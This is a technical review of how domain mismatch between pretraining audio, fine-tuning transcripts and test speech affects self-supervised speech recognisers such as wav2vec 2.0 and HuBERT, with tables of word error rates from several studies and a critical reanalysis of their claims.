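# Domain skew in the pretraining data of self-supervised speech models and its effect on unseen speaking styles

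## How self-supervised speech models are trained, and what a domain is

A recogniser is a system for automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text. Developers long trained recognisers on transcribed recordings, often thousands of hours of them, but most of the world's languages have far less transcribed speech than that. Self-supervised speech models need much less of it because they first learn from untranscribed audio, by predicting or identifying hidden parts of the signal. This stage is called pretraining. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, developers use a smaller amount of transcribed speech to turn the pretrained model into a recogniser. The models that set this pattern were wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook AI published in 2020, and HuBERT, which followed in 2021.

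Untranscribed audio is easy to collect in bulk, but most of it usually comes from one or two genres. Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on recordings from LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. Other models were trained on parliament sessions, television or online video. Domain skew means that one genre dominates either set of training data. It tends to raise the finished recogniser's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, on ways of speaking that the genre lacks. Some recognisers are trained with supervision from the start, including OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of audio. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat Whisper as a separate family in *Speech and Language Processing*.

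### Pretraining: wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

The *wav2vec 2.0* model (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes in the raw waveform as 16,000 numbers (samples) per second. Seven convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide along the signal, shorten it in stages. The filters move five positions at a time in the first layer and two at a time in the other six. These strides multiply to 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, so the layers produce about fifty vectors (frames) per second, each summarising 25 milliseconds of sound.

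The training procedure then masks some of the frames. It picks 6.5% of them at random as starting points, and replaces each starting frame and the nine after it with the same learned placeholder. Spans can overlap, so about 49% of the frames end up hidden, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. When Baevski and colleagues masked single frames instead of spans, the task became trivial and the resulting recogniser was poor.

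A Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, then reads the partly masked sequence and outputs a context vector for each frame. Meanwhile a quantiser receives the same frames unmasked and rounds each one to an entry in a finite inventory. It has two codebooks of 320 entries and takes one entry from each, which allows up to 102,400 combinations. For every masked frame, the model must pick the true quantised vector from a line-up that also contains 100 distractors, drawn from other masked frames of the same recording. The contrastive loss measures how badly it does:

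$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the Transformer's context vector at the masked frame $t$, and $q_t$ is the frame's true quantised vector. $Q_t$ is the set of all 101 candidates, and $\tilde{q}$ is each candidate in turn. The function sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Dividing by the temperature $\kappa$, set to 0.1, widens that range to −10 to 10, so modest differences in similarity become large differences in probability. The whole fraction is the probability that the model assigns to $q_t$. A model that guesses uniformly gives each candidate a probability of 1/101, for a loss of about 4.6. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of $q_t$ approaches one. A second term, with a small weight, rewards even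 use of the codebook entries.

Because the distractors come from the same recording, they mostly share its speaker, microphone and room. Those properties do little to identify the missing frame, so the model has to infer it from the surrounding sounds. Quantising the targets also discourages the model from relying on such properties. When Baevski and colleagues left the targets unquantised, the model picked the right candidate more often (78% of the time, up from 62%), but the word error rate after fine-tuning rose from 7.97% to 8.58%. They attribute this to traces of speaker and background in the continuous targets, which make the task easier but the learning less useful for recognition.

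The loss has no term for genre, but the model learns to fill gaps using regularities in its pretraining audio. That audio was either the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of LibriVox readings, or 53,200 hours from LibriVox more broadly.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) kept the encoder and masking of wav2vec 2.0 but replaced the task of choosing the correct target from several candidates with classification. Before training, the k-means algorithm sorts the frames into 100 clusters by simple spectral features, and the model learns to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. In a second round, the first model's internal features are sorted into 500 clusters, which become the new training labels. The two methods gave similar results. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech, the large models had word error rates of 4.7% (HuBERT) and 4.8% (wav2vec 2.0) on the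 easier LibriSpeech test set.

### Fine-tuning and decoding with CTC

Fine-tuning adds one layer on top of the Transformer to convert each context vector into probabilities for the letters of the alphabet and a few other symbols. In both models, the convolutional encoder stays frozen while the Transformer adapts to the transcribed speech. This training is difficult because a transcript gives the letters in order but does not show which of the fifty frames in each second belong to which letter.

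Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced, gets round this by considering every possible alignment. It adds a blank symbol to the alphabet, so that each frame emits either a character or a blank. To read off the text, one merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Over six frames, "c c – a t t" and "c a a – t –" both collapse to "cat". A double letter needs a blank between its two halves, or "hello" would come out as "helo". The probability of a transcript $Y$ given audio $X$ is then a sum over alignments:

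$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{X,Y}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

$\mathcal{A}_{X,Y}$ is the set of alignments that collapse to $Y$, $a_t$ is the symbol that alignment $A$ has at frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. Training raises this probability for the correct transcripts. A 50-character text and 100 frames allow almost 10<sup>40</sup> alignments (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*), so the computation merges partial alignments that have reached the same point instead of listing every alignment.

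Greedy decoding is the simplest way to get text out of the trained model: take the most probable symbol at each frame and collapse the result. It can go wrong when several alignments support the same text, because it follows only the single best alignment. Beam search keeps a number of candidate texts alive and adds up the alignments behind each one. It also leaves room for an external language model, a separate model of word sequences that has learned from text alone. HuBERT's decoder looks for the text that maximises

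$$\log p_{\mathrm{CTC}}(Y \mid X) + w_1 \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(Y) + w_2 |Y|$$

where $P_{\mathrm{LM}}(Y)$ is the language model's probability for the text and $w_1$ sets how much that counts against the acoustic evidence. $|Y|$ is the text's length. Its weight $w_2$ is there to offset the language model's preference for short outputs.

CTC treats the symbols at different frames as independent of one another, given the audio. Hannun calls this a bad assumption for many tasks, since the letters of a word depend on each other, but notes that it could allow a recogniser trained on telephone calls between friends to move to customer-support calls with a new language model and the same acoustic model. The two models are not fully separate, however, because the layers beneath the CTC output can learn an internal language model, a set of expectations about letter and word sequences, from the fine-tuning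 transcripts.

### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). One aligns the output with a reference transcript so as to need the fewest corrections, counts the substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$), and divides by the number of words in the reference ($N$):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Li, in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example that contains all three kinds of error:

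| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | pittsburgh | – | is | a | city | of | bridge |
| Output | pitts | berger | is | – | city | off | bridge |
| Error | substitution | insertion | | deletion | | substitution | |

Four errors against six reference words give a WER of 67%. Insertions add to the error count but not to the number of reference words, so a very bad output can score above 100%. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, using characters instead of words. A fall from 10% to 8% is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20%, and papers report both.

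The score also depends on the reference transcript being correct, which is harder to ensure for conversation than for reading. Gabler, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering Read and Spontaneous Speech*, put the usual error in transcripts of spontaneous speech at 5% to 10%. In one example, a German speaker mentions a "Reflow-Ofen", a kind of oven. One annotator marked part of the term as incomprehensible, and another transcript has "offen" (open) in place of "Ofen". A recogniser that wrote the correct word would be marked wrong in both cases.

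Baevski and colleagues' results for their large model show that word error rate (WER) depends heavily on decoding choices. They pretrained the model on 53,200 hours of LibriVox audio and tested it on LibriSpeech's easier test set. A 4-gram language model scores each word from the three before it.

| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | WER, no language model | WER, 4-gram model | WER, Transformer language model |
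|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 hour | 17.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 10 hours | 6.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 100 hours | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 960 hours | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

With ten minutes of transcripts and no language model, the recogniser spells words as they sound, writing "coud" for "could" and "wil" for "will". It mostly lacks knowledge of English spelling, which the language model supplies. That language model learned from the text collection that accompanies LibriSpeech, and Baevski and colleagues tuned its weight on LibriSpeech's development recordings. The 4.8% word error rate therefore depends on both the text and the audio closely matching audiobooks. The same language model might help much less with speech that uses different vocabulary and phrasing.

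### What makes up a domain

Speech researchers use "domain" loosely, often as a synonym for "dataset". Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, define it as a group of characteristics that the utterances in a dataset share, and split it into four factors:

- **Acoustics:** the microphone, the room and any signal processing.
- **Phonetics:** the set of speech sounds, the patterns in which they combine, and prosody, which covers rhythm, pitch and loudness across an utterance.
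- **Vocabulary:** the words speakers use, from the technical terms of biologists to everyday talk.
- **Word order:** which words tend to follow which.

They leave out a speaker's individual timbre, on the ground that it cannot be grouped across a dataset.

Speaking style is not a separate factor in this list because it affects several of the factors at once. People who speak spontaneously shorten or drop sounds and vary their speed, which changes the phonetics. They also restart sentences, repeat themselves and insert fillers such as "um", which changes word order and vocabulary. Acoustics tend to vary with style too, since people read books aloud in quiet rooms and chat over the telephone or at dinner. Any of these differences can cause a drop in accuracy between two datasets, and a simple comparison will not show which. Wepner found in the doctoral thesis *When does it harm to be incomplete*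 that Transformer-based recognisers seem robust to fillers but still have trouble with more complex disfluencies, which involve context-dependent sequences of words.

Gabler and colleagues distinguish style from mode, which the everyday labels "read" and "spontaneous" mix together. Style ranges from planned to unplanned. Mode depends on whether the text or the sound came first. Recited speech is read from an existing text, while transcribed speech is recorded first and written down afterwards. Audiobooks are planned and recited, and casual conversation is unplanned and transcribed. News broadcasts are planned but often transcribed, because the script is unavailable.

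### Grades of spontaneity

The sociolinguist William Labov distinguished reading, careful speech in an interview, and casual conversation. Later work on speech recognisers mostly had people label how spontaneous the speech was, either for a whole corpus or for single broadcasts or segments. *Unraveling Spontaneous Speech Dimensions for Cross-Corpus ASR System Evaluation for French* (Evain, Rossato and Portet, 2024) proposes four axes for grading spontaneity from a recording's description: the situation (how far a place or a role, such as interviewer, constrains the talk), the intimacy between the speakers, the channel (face to face, video or telephone) and the type of communication (two people, a group or the public).

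They then tested the first two axes on face-to-face conversations between two people. All their recognisers started from one French wav2vec 2.0 model, pretrained on 7,000 hours of audio, including 1,626 hours of radio and only 127 hours labelled as spontaneous speech. They fine-tuned it once on read sentences from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection, and once on spontaneous speech from French corpora. They decoded greedily, without a language model.

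| Fine-tuning data | WER on read sentences (Common Voice) | WER on interviews between strangers | WER on interviews between friends | WER on friends chatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, 660 hours | 11.92% | 38.55% | 60.73% | 86.29% |
| Spontaneous, about 370 hours | 24.90% | 15.46% | 28.09% | 58.25% |

In both rows, the WER rises as speech becomes more spontaneous. A more casual situation raises it more than familiarity between the speakers does. Evain and colleagues urge caution because each conversational test set contains less than two hours of speech from a handful of recordings, which may also differ in sound quality. They could not find enough casual conversation between strangers, so they tested only three of the four combinations of situation and familiarity.

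In the second row, fine-tuning on spontaneous speech reduced errors in every conversational set, but the gap between the easiest and hardest sets shrank only from 47.7 to 42.8 points. Some of the remaining gap may be intrinsic, because words that a speaker doesn't fully pronounce are hard to recognize whatever the training data. Some may come from a remaining mismatch with the pretraining data, which included little spontaneous speech.

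Error rates rise similarly in English. Jurafsky and Martin list approximate error rates for strong systems around 2023–24: 1.4% on the easier LibriSpeech set, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties. They suggest that people speak more slowly and clearly when they read without an audience or talk to a machine. But the dinner parties were also recorded with distant microphones and had four guests at a time, so spontaneity doesn't fully explain the 25.5% error rate.

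### Three places where the data can disagree

A self-supervised recogniser processes speech in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in use, and the test set represents the speech it processes in use. If the pretraining, fine-tuning and test sets each come from a single domain, there are five possible cases. All three domains can match, all three can differ, or any two can match while the third differs.

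| Pretraining audio | Fine-tuning transcripts | Test speech | Status of the test speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Audiobooks | Audiobooks | In-domain for both training stages |
| Audiobooks | Telephone calls | Telephone calls | Out-of-domain for pretraining only |
| Telephone calls | Audiobooks | Telephone calls | Out-of-domain for fine-tuning only |
| Audiobooks | Audiobooks | Telephone calls | Out-of-domain for both |
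| Audiobooks | Parliament sessions | Telephone calls | Out-of-domain for both, and the training sets differ too |

The original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT results on LibriSpeech all belong in the first row, including the scores on the harder test set, "other". The speakers in "other" are also reading books aloud, so it does not test unfamiliar speech. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the makers of LibriSpeech ran an existing recogniser over all the recordings, ranked the speakers by WER and put the worse half into "other".

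A developer can address a mismatch in pretraining through continued pretraining, which is further self-supervised training of the existing model on untranscribed audio from the new domain. Fixing a mismatch in fine-tuning usually requires new transcripts, which are expensive, although a suitable external language model may make up for part of the mismatch. Real collections also mix domains, so a test set can match only a small part of the pretraining audio. Transcripts can differ even when the speech is similar. If the fine-tuning annotators left out every "um" and the test annotators wrote them all down, the WER rises.

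Speech is therefore "out-of-domain" only relative to a particular dataset. In the French experiment, the Common Voice sentences were in-domain for the first round of fine-tuning and out-of-domain for the second. The WER on these sentences rose from 11.92% to 24.90%, although the recordings and the pretrained model were the same.

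## Audiobooks, talks and telephone calls: the 2021 experiment that crossed all three stages

The French experiment used a single pretrained model and changed only the fine-tuning transcripts. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) also changed the pretraining audio, and they tested the resulting wav2vec 2.0 models on several kinds of English speech. They presented the work at Interspeech, a speech technology conference.

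The 2021 experiment used pretraining audio from three domains: 960 hours of audiobooks (LibriSpeech), 452 hours of conference talks (TED-LIUM) and about 2,300 hours of telephone conversations (Switchboard and Fisher). The researchers pretrained seven models, one for each domain alone, one for each pair and one for all three. They then made three fine-tuned versions of each model, using ten hours of transcribed audiobooks for one, talks for another and telephone calls for the third, which produced 21 recognisers. They tested these on the same three domains and on three others that appeared in neither training stage: newspaper text read aloud (Wall Street Journal), Wikipedia sentences recorded by volunteers (Common Voice) and speeches in the European Parliament (VoxPopuli).

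All seven models used the smaller "base" architecture of wav2vec 2.0 and the same pretraining settings, including 800,000 training steps regardless of the amount of audio. Hsu and colleagues always decoded with an n-gram language model built from text in the test domain. When they skipped pretraining and trained on the ten hours alone, training diverged and produced no usable recogniser.

### Adding untranscribed speech from the target domain

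The telephone test shows the largest effects. These are the WERs on its validation set, RT03:

| Pretraining audio | Fine-tuned on talks | Fine-tuned on audiobooks | Fine-tuned on telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 35.7% | 34.6% | 18.7% |
| Audiobooks | 33.6% | 36.5% | 18.2% |
| Talks and audiobooks | 29.7% | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| Telephone calls | 18.9% | 19.3% | 10.8% |
| Telephone calls and talks | 16.2% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
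| Telephone calls and audiobooks | 17.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| All three | 17.4% | 16.9% | 10.8% |

For recognisers trained only on transcribed talks or audiobooks, adding telephone calls to the pretraining audio cut the WER on calls by 41% to 56% in relative terms. Adding target-domain audio also lowered the WER in every comparison on the audiobook and talk tests. The benefit was smallest for talks, where it was sometimes under 10%.

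The table also shows that ten hours of transcribed calls reduced errors about as much as 2,300 hours of untranscribed calls. A recogniser pretrained and fine-tuned only on audiobooks got 36.5% of the words wrong. Fine-tuning on the transcribed calls instead lowered that to 18.2%, and pretraining on the untranscribed calls instead lowered it to 19.3%. Making both changes lowered it to 10.8%, so each kind of telephone data helped even when the other was already in use.

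Adding audiobooks to the pretraining data of a model pretrained on talks still helped when the model was fine-tuned on more transcribed talks. With ten hours of transcribed talks, the addition cut the WER on LibriSpeech's harder validation set from 23.44% to 12.81%. With 100 hours, it cut the WER from 18.35% to 9.84%, almost the same relative reduction.

Adding audio makes the pretraining set larger as well as closer to the test speech. Hsu and colleagues separated the two by fixing the total at 450 hours and varying the mix of talks and audiobooks. They tested on the same harder LibriSpeech set:

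| Talks | Audiobooks | Fine-tuned on talks | Fine-tuned on audiobooks | Fine-tuned on telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 h | 0 h | 23.06% | 16.08% | 28.72% |
| 337.5 h | 112.5 h | 15.97% | 12.61% | 20.83% |
| 225 h | 225 h | 14.46% | 11.52% | 18.27% |
| 112.5 h | 337.5 h | 14.15% | 11.00% | 18.83% |
| 0 h | 450 h | 15.74% | 10.75% | 18.86% |

So similarity matters even when quantity stays the same. Replacing only a quarter of the talks with matching audio, in this case audiobooks, gave 65% to 80% of the largest improvement in each column.

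When the transcripts came from talks, removing the last talks from pretraining raised the recogniser's error rate from 14.15% to 15.74%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that some pretraining audio should match the fine-tuning domain. That seems reasonable for the recogniser fine-tuned on talks, but it cannot explain why an even mix was best for the one fine-tuned on telephone calls, since none of these models was pretrained on calls. The even mix's advantage was only about half a point, and it may be due to chance because there is only one figure per setting.

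A more recent and much larger experiment also favours target-domain pretraining for telephone speech. In *Responsible ASR*, Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of untranscribed customer-service calls and fine-tuned it on 50 transcribed hours per language. Its WER was 15.4% for Indian English and 19.0% for Hindi. MMS, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on more than a thousand languages, had WERs of 27.3% and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the same transcripts. A third recogniser with no pretraining did better than MMS, at 24.1% and 28.9%. The MMS model had a different architecture from the other two, so the pretraining audio may not account for the whole difference. In English, a supervised Nvidia model trained on transcribed speech from elsewhere and fine-tuned on the same 50 hours did about as well as the model pretrained on calls, at 15.2%.

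### Joint and continued pretraining

A developer with a pretrained model may not want to start again for each new domain, so Hsu and colleagues compared two ways of adding audiobooks to 450 hours of talks. In joint pretraining, they trained a new model on both collections together for 400,000 steps. In continued pretraining, they took a model already trained on talks for 400,000 steps and trained it further on audiobooks alone. The table gives WERs on the harder LibriSpeech validation set after fine-tuning on talks.

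| Audiobooks added | Extra steps for continued pretraining | Joint | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.06% | 23.06% |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 22.93% | 22.75% |
| 1 hour | 25,000 | 22.09% | 22.25% |
| 10 hours | 50,000 | 21.83% | 21.77% |
| 100 hours | 100,000 | 18.80% | 18.82% |
| 960 hours | 400,000 | 13.19% | 13.91% |

Continued and joint pretraining gave similar results throughout. Continued pretraining saves computation when the new collection is small, since 100 hours took 100,000 extra steps, compared with 400,000 for joint pretraining from scratch. With 960 hours, joint pretraining was slightly better and needed half as many steps in total. Ten hours of untranscribed audio hardly helped under either method, whereas ten hours of transcribed audio had halved the WER on telephone calls.

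These figures are not fully consistent with the 450-hour experiment, in which 112.5 hours of audiobooks and 337.5 hours of talks gave 15.97%. Here, 100 hours of audiobooks and 450 hours of talks gave 18.80%, almost three points worse with nearly the same amount of matching audio. The share of audiobooks was lower, at 18% instead of 25%, and the sampled hours may also have differed in their number of readers. Hsu and colleagues do not say how they chose the hours. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how many hours another project would need.

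Continued pretraining can also make a model lose what it learned from its earlier audio, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested for this in *Boosting Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with Self-Supervision* (2022), using a base model pretrained on LibriSpeech and fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks. Its WER on RT03 was 35.9%. Continued pretraining on 319 hours of Switchboard lowered this to 24.8%, and mixing some audiobooks back in, which they call data replay, lowered it to 22.0%. Because the fine-tuning data was audiobooks, the model apparently benefited from retaining what it had learned from audiobooks in pretraining, which fits the advice to keep some pretraining audio from the fine-tuning domain.

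Replay did not help in every setting. Zhu and colleagues also trained the recogniser on its own transcripts of the telephone audio, together with the real audiobook transcripts. The error rate was 16.9% without replay and 17.7% with it, perhaps because training on both domains at once already prevented forgetting. In *FusDom*, Seth, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) instead kept a frozen copy of the earlier model and let the model use its features during continued pretraining. They report that this improved results in the new domain by 0.2 to 7.3 points without reducing accuracy in the old one. Researchers have since also used continued pretraining to adapt models to everyday speech, including colloquial Finnish.

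### Pretraining on several domains

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether varied pretraining audio makes a recogniser more robust to kinds of speech absent from its training data. With fine-tuning on talks, the average WER over all six test domains fell from 19.98% when pretraining used only audiobooks to 17.25% with two pretraining domains and 15.42% with three.

That average mixes two effects, however, because three of the six test domains are also the pretraining domains. Moving from two domains to three turned telephone calls from an absent domain into a present one, and their WER dropped from 29.7% to 17.4%. This drop alone lowers a six-way average by 2.05 points, more than the whole fall from 17.25% to 15.42%. Averaging the published figures for only the three unseen domains gives a different picture:

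| Pretraining audio | Six domains, fine-tuned on talks | Unseen domains, fine-tuned on talks | Unseen domains, fine-tuned on audiobooks | Unseen domains, fine-tuned on telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19.98% | 20.63% | 19.72% | 27.12% |
| Audiobooks and talks | 17.25% | 17.46% | 16.59% | 21.44% |
| All three | 15.42% | 17.53% | 17.00% | 18.92% |

Adding a second domain clearly helped on unseen speech. Adding telephone calls as a third made little difference or did slight harm, unless the transcripts also came from telephone calls. The third domain also made results worse on familiar speech. After fine-tuning on audiobooks, WER rose from 8.91% to 9.67% on talks and from 9.71% to 10.39% on audiobooks. Telephone calls made up over 60% of the combined audio, so the other two domains probably made up a much smaller share of the model's training than before.

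The more varied collections also contained more hours, so variety was not the only change, but quantity does not explain everything. With transcripts from talks, 2,300 hours of telephone calls gave a worse average on the unseen domains (27.2%) than 452 hours of talks (22.3%).

In the same paper, a larger model pretrained on several domains did very well on an unseen one. It had about 300 million parameters and was pretrained on the telephone collections, Common Voice and 60,000 hours of audiobooks from Libri-light. After fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, it had an error rate of 5.38% on the TED-LIUM test set without having trained on any talks. The best supervised recogniser trained on talks had 5.6% at the time. In *Phonological Level wav2vec2-based Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis Method* (2023), the released version had an error rate of 7.3% in recognising individual speech sounds, against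 7.8% for a large model pretrained only on audiobooks.

Later results on pooling domains are mixed. Sukhadia and Umesh (2022), in *Channel-Aware Pretraining of Joint Encoder-Decoder Self-Supervised Model for Telephonic-Speech ASR*, added a decoder to HuBERT and pretrained it on 360 hours of audiobooks, 300 hours of Switchboard or both. After fine-tuning on 100 hours of Switchboard, the WER on telephone calls was 17.8% with audiobooks, 16.8% with calls and 13.2% with both. The pooled set was about twice as large, so the gain may again come from variety, quantity or both. Pretraining on calls beat pretraining on audiobooks by only one point, far less than Hsu and colleagues had found, perhaps because this study used fewer untranscribed calls and more transcribed ones.

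In *Heterogeneous Self-Supervised Acoustic Pre-Training with Local Constraints*, Cui, Saif and colleagues (2025) found that pooling pretraining data from several sources gave a higher WER on LibriSpeech than using audiobooks alone. They pretrained a model of 70 million parameters on about 2,000 hours of broadcast news, dictation, meetings, British English and audiobooks. After fine-tuning on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, it had WERs of 12.4% on the easier test set and 24.5% on the harder one, compared with 7.4% and 20.1% when they pretrained it only on the audiobooks. Hsu and colleagues had seen almost no change in the comparable case (10.53% to 10.39%), but with a somewhat larger model and a different pretraining task. Cui and colleagues then changed the training so that a few further steps on any one source would bring the model close to its best for that source. After three rounds of alternating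 this with ordinary pretraining, the pooled model had WERs of 9.4% and 18.2%, which was better than audiobooks alone on the harder set but worse on the easier one.

Selecting pretraining data for variety also helped little in *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 25,000 hours of mixed English speech and kept half of it for pretraining. A random half gave a WER of 18.54%. Choosing for varied acoustics or content gave about 18.4%, and choosing for varied speakers gave 17.97%. Keeping the longest utterances gave 17.77%, which was better than using the full collection (18.08%). However, the test set had the same mixture of speech as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether variety helps with a domain missing from that data.

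### The claim that 66–73% of the gap closes

The abstract's main figure is that pretraining on untranscribed target-domain audio closes 66–73% of the gap between having target-domain transcripts and not having them. It comes from the large model, which Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned on all of LibriSpeech or all of Switchboard. The calculation is

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{proposed}}{\text{baseline} - \text{topline}}$$

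The topline is the WER of the large model fine-tuned on Switchboard, and the proposed system is the same model fine-tuned on audiobooks. The baseline is a supervised recogniser from *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020), trained on LibriSpeech transcripts without pretraining. The three telephone tests are RT03, CallHome (calls between family members) and the Switchboard part of a test set from 2000.

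| Test set | Baseline | Proposed | Topline | Calculation | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT03 | 27.5% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 14.5 / 19.8 | 73.2% |
| Switchboard | 19.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 9.5 / 14.4 | 66.0% |
| CallHome | 26.4% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 11.8 / 16.5 | 71.5% |

The arithmetic is right, but besides telephone audio, the baseline also lacks Common Voice, the 60,000 hours of audiobooks and any self-supervised pretraining. A large model pretrained on everything except the telephone calls would have been a better baseline, but Hsu and colleagues did not train one.

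A second calculation, for the base models, gives shares from 73.5% to 98.0%. Here the baseline is pretrained, but only on the domain of its transcripts, while the proposed model is pretrained on all three domains. The two highest shares, 95.8% and 98.0%, also depend on baselines that failed almost completely, with WERs above 94%.

The published base-model results allow a cleaner comparison, between pretraining on the two non-target domains and pretraining on all three. For RT03, the share of the gap closed is (29.7 − 17.4) / (29.7 − 10.8), or 65%, with transcripts from talks and 66% with audiobook transcripts. The figures are 68% and 70% when audiobooks are the target, but only 45% and 55% for talks. So the main figure holds up fairly well for telephone speech, even though the paper's own calculation does not isolate the effect.

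Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives a lower estimate. Continued pretraining cut their base model's error rate on RT03 from 35.9% to 24.8%, and fine-tuning the continued model on transcribed calls brought it to 12.4%. Continued pretraining therefore closed 47% of the gap, or 59% with replay. They had only 319 hours of untranscribed calls, so the lower shares may partly reflect the smaller collection. Even with 66% of the gap closed, the recogniser without telephone transcripts still made twice as many errors on the Switchboard test as the one with them.

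### Why two stages of telephone speech failed elsewhere

One of the 21 recognisers had only telephone speech in both training stages. On RT03 it tied for the best result, at 10.8%. Its WER on the other domains was between 94.4% and almost 100%:

| Test speech | WER |
|---|---|
| Telephone calls (RT03) | 10.80% |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 94.38% |
| Common Voice | 94.53% |
| Wall Street Journal | 99.25% |
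| Talks | 99.63% |
| European Parliament | 99.97% |

A recogniser that outputs nothing has a WER of exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion, so many of these transcripts may have been nearly empty. Hsu and colleagues neither break down the errors nor explain the failure. The failure disappeared when either stage included another domain. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on ten hours of audiobooks gave WERs of 14.82% on talks and 20.36% on audiobooks. Fine-tuning on telephone calls after pretraining on talks also avoided the failure, with WERs of 11.32% on talks and 27.50% on audiobooks.

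The most likely cause is the difference in the recordings' frequency range. A digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the telephone collections, at 8,000 samples per second, stop at 4 kHz. The other collections contain speech up to at least 8 kHz. Hsu and colleagues converted everything to 16,000 samples per second, which matches the model's input rate but cannot restore the missing frequencies. The telephone-only recogniser had therefore never been trained on speech with frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz. Ten hours of non-telephone recordings may have been enough for the Transformer to learn to handle them.

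Results from older supervised recognisers support this explanation. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained one on the same 2,300 hours of calls, with transcripts, and gave it only the frequencies below 4 kHz. It had a WER of 9.3% on talks and 18.8% on the harder audiobook set. In *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Mac, Cui and colleagues (2019) tested a telephone-trained recogniser on ordinary recordings reduced to 8 kHz sampling. Its average WER was 23.6%, against 17.2% for a recogniser trained on ordinary recordings. Both telephone recognisers got worse on other domains but did not collapse, so conversational style alone is unlikely to cause a collapse.

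Neither comparison is conclusive, because both recognisers were trained on far more than ten hours of transcribed speech and neither used wav2vec 2.0. A direct test would be to remove the frequencies above 4 kHz from the audiobooks and run the failed recogniser on them again. Sampling rate remains a practical concern because the main self-supervised models still need audio sampled at 16 kHz, as Huang, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *MSR-HuBERT*. When they gave a HuBERT model 48 kHz recordings without converting them, the WER was 38.18% instead of 5.61%. They did not test 8 kHz audio.

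### Style, recording and vocabulary changed together

The missing frequencies also make the successful results harder to interpret. When telephone audio in pretraining lowers the WER on calls, the model may have learned about conversation, telephone sound or both. Sukhadia and Umesh provide some evidence from an experiment in which they reduced the fine-tuning and test recordings to 8 kHz sampling. Pretraining on telephone calls then gave a lower WER on talks than pretraining on audiobooks (17.3% against 18.9%), but a higher WER on the easier audiobook test (14.2% against 13.2%). They attribute this to speaking style, since talks are less scripted than audiobooks and so closer to conversation. The differences are small, and the pretraining sets still differed in recording quality, so this is only weak evidence for an effect of style.

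The recordings also differed in length. In the versions that Likhomanenko and colleagues describe, LibriSpeech training utterances average 12.3 seconds and 33 words, while telephone utterances average 3.7 seconds and 11 words. This difference could matter in pretraining too, given Whetten and colleagues' result for long utterances. Hsu and colleagues treated datasets as one domain if the same process had produced them. This definition is practical, but it means that domains can differ in all these properties at once. Sanabria and colleagues later varied single properties of the pretraining speech to separate their effects.

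Vocabulary is harder to assess because of the language model. Likhomanenko and colleagues had built the telephone language model from the Switchboard and Fisher transcripts, and Hsu and colleagues used it in every telephone test. The setting "without transcribed telephone speech" therefore still included the text of about 2,300 hours of transcribed calls. The acoustic model was not trained on those transcripts paired with audio, but a developer with only untranscribed calls would not have the text.

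Language models correct spelling errors in transcripts of telephone calls, as they did in Baevski and colleagues' audiobook tests. Zhu and colleagues' recogniser output "det" for "debt" and "reallye" for "really" without a language model, but got both words right with one.

A language model can also make domain differences look smaller. When Likhomanenko and colleagues tested their supervised recognisers on RT03 without a language model, the one trained on audiobooks had a WER of 36.6% and the one trained on telephone calls had 12.0%, a gap of 24.6 points. With the telephone language model, the WERs were 28.3% and 10.4%, a gap of 17.9 points. Language models could have reduced the gaps in Hsu and colleagues' results by a similar amount, but they published no results without one.

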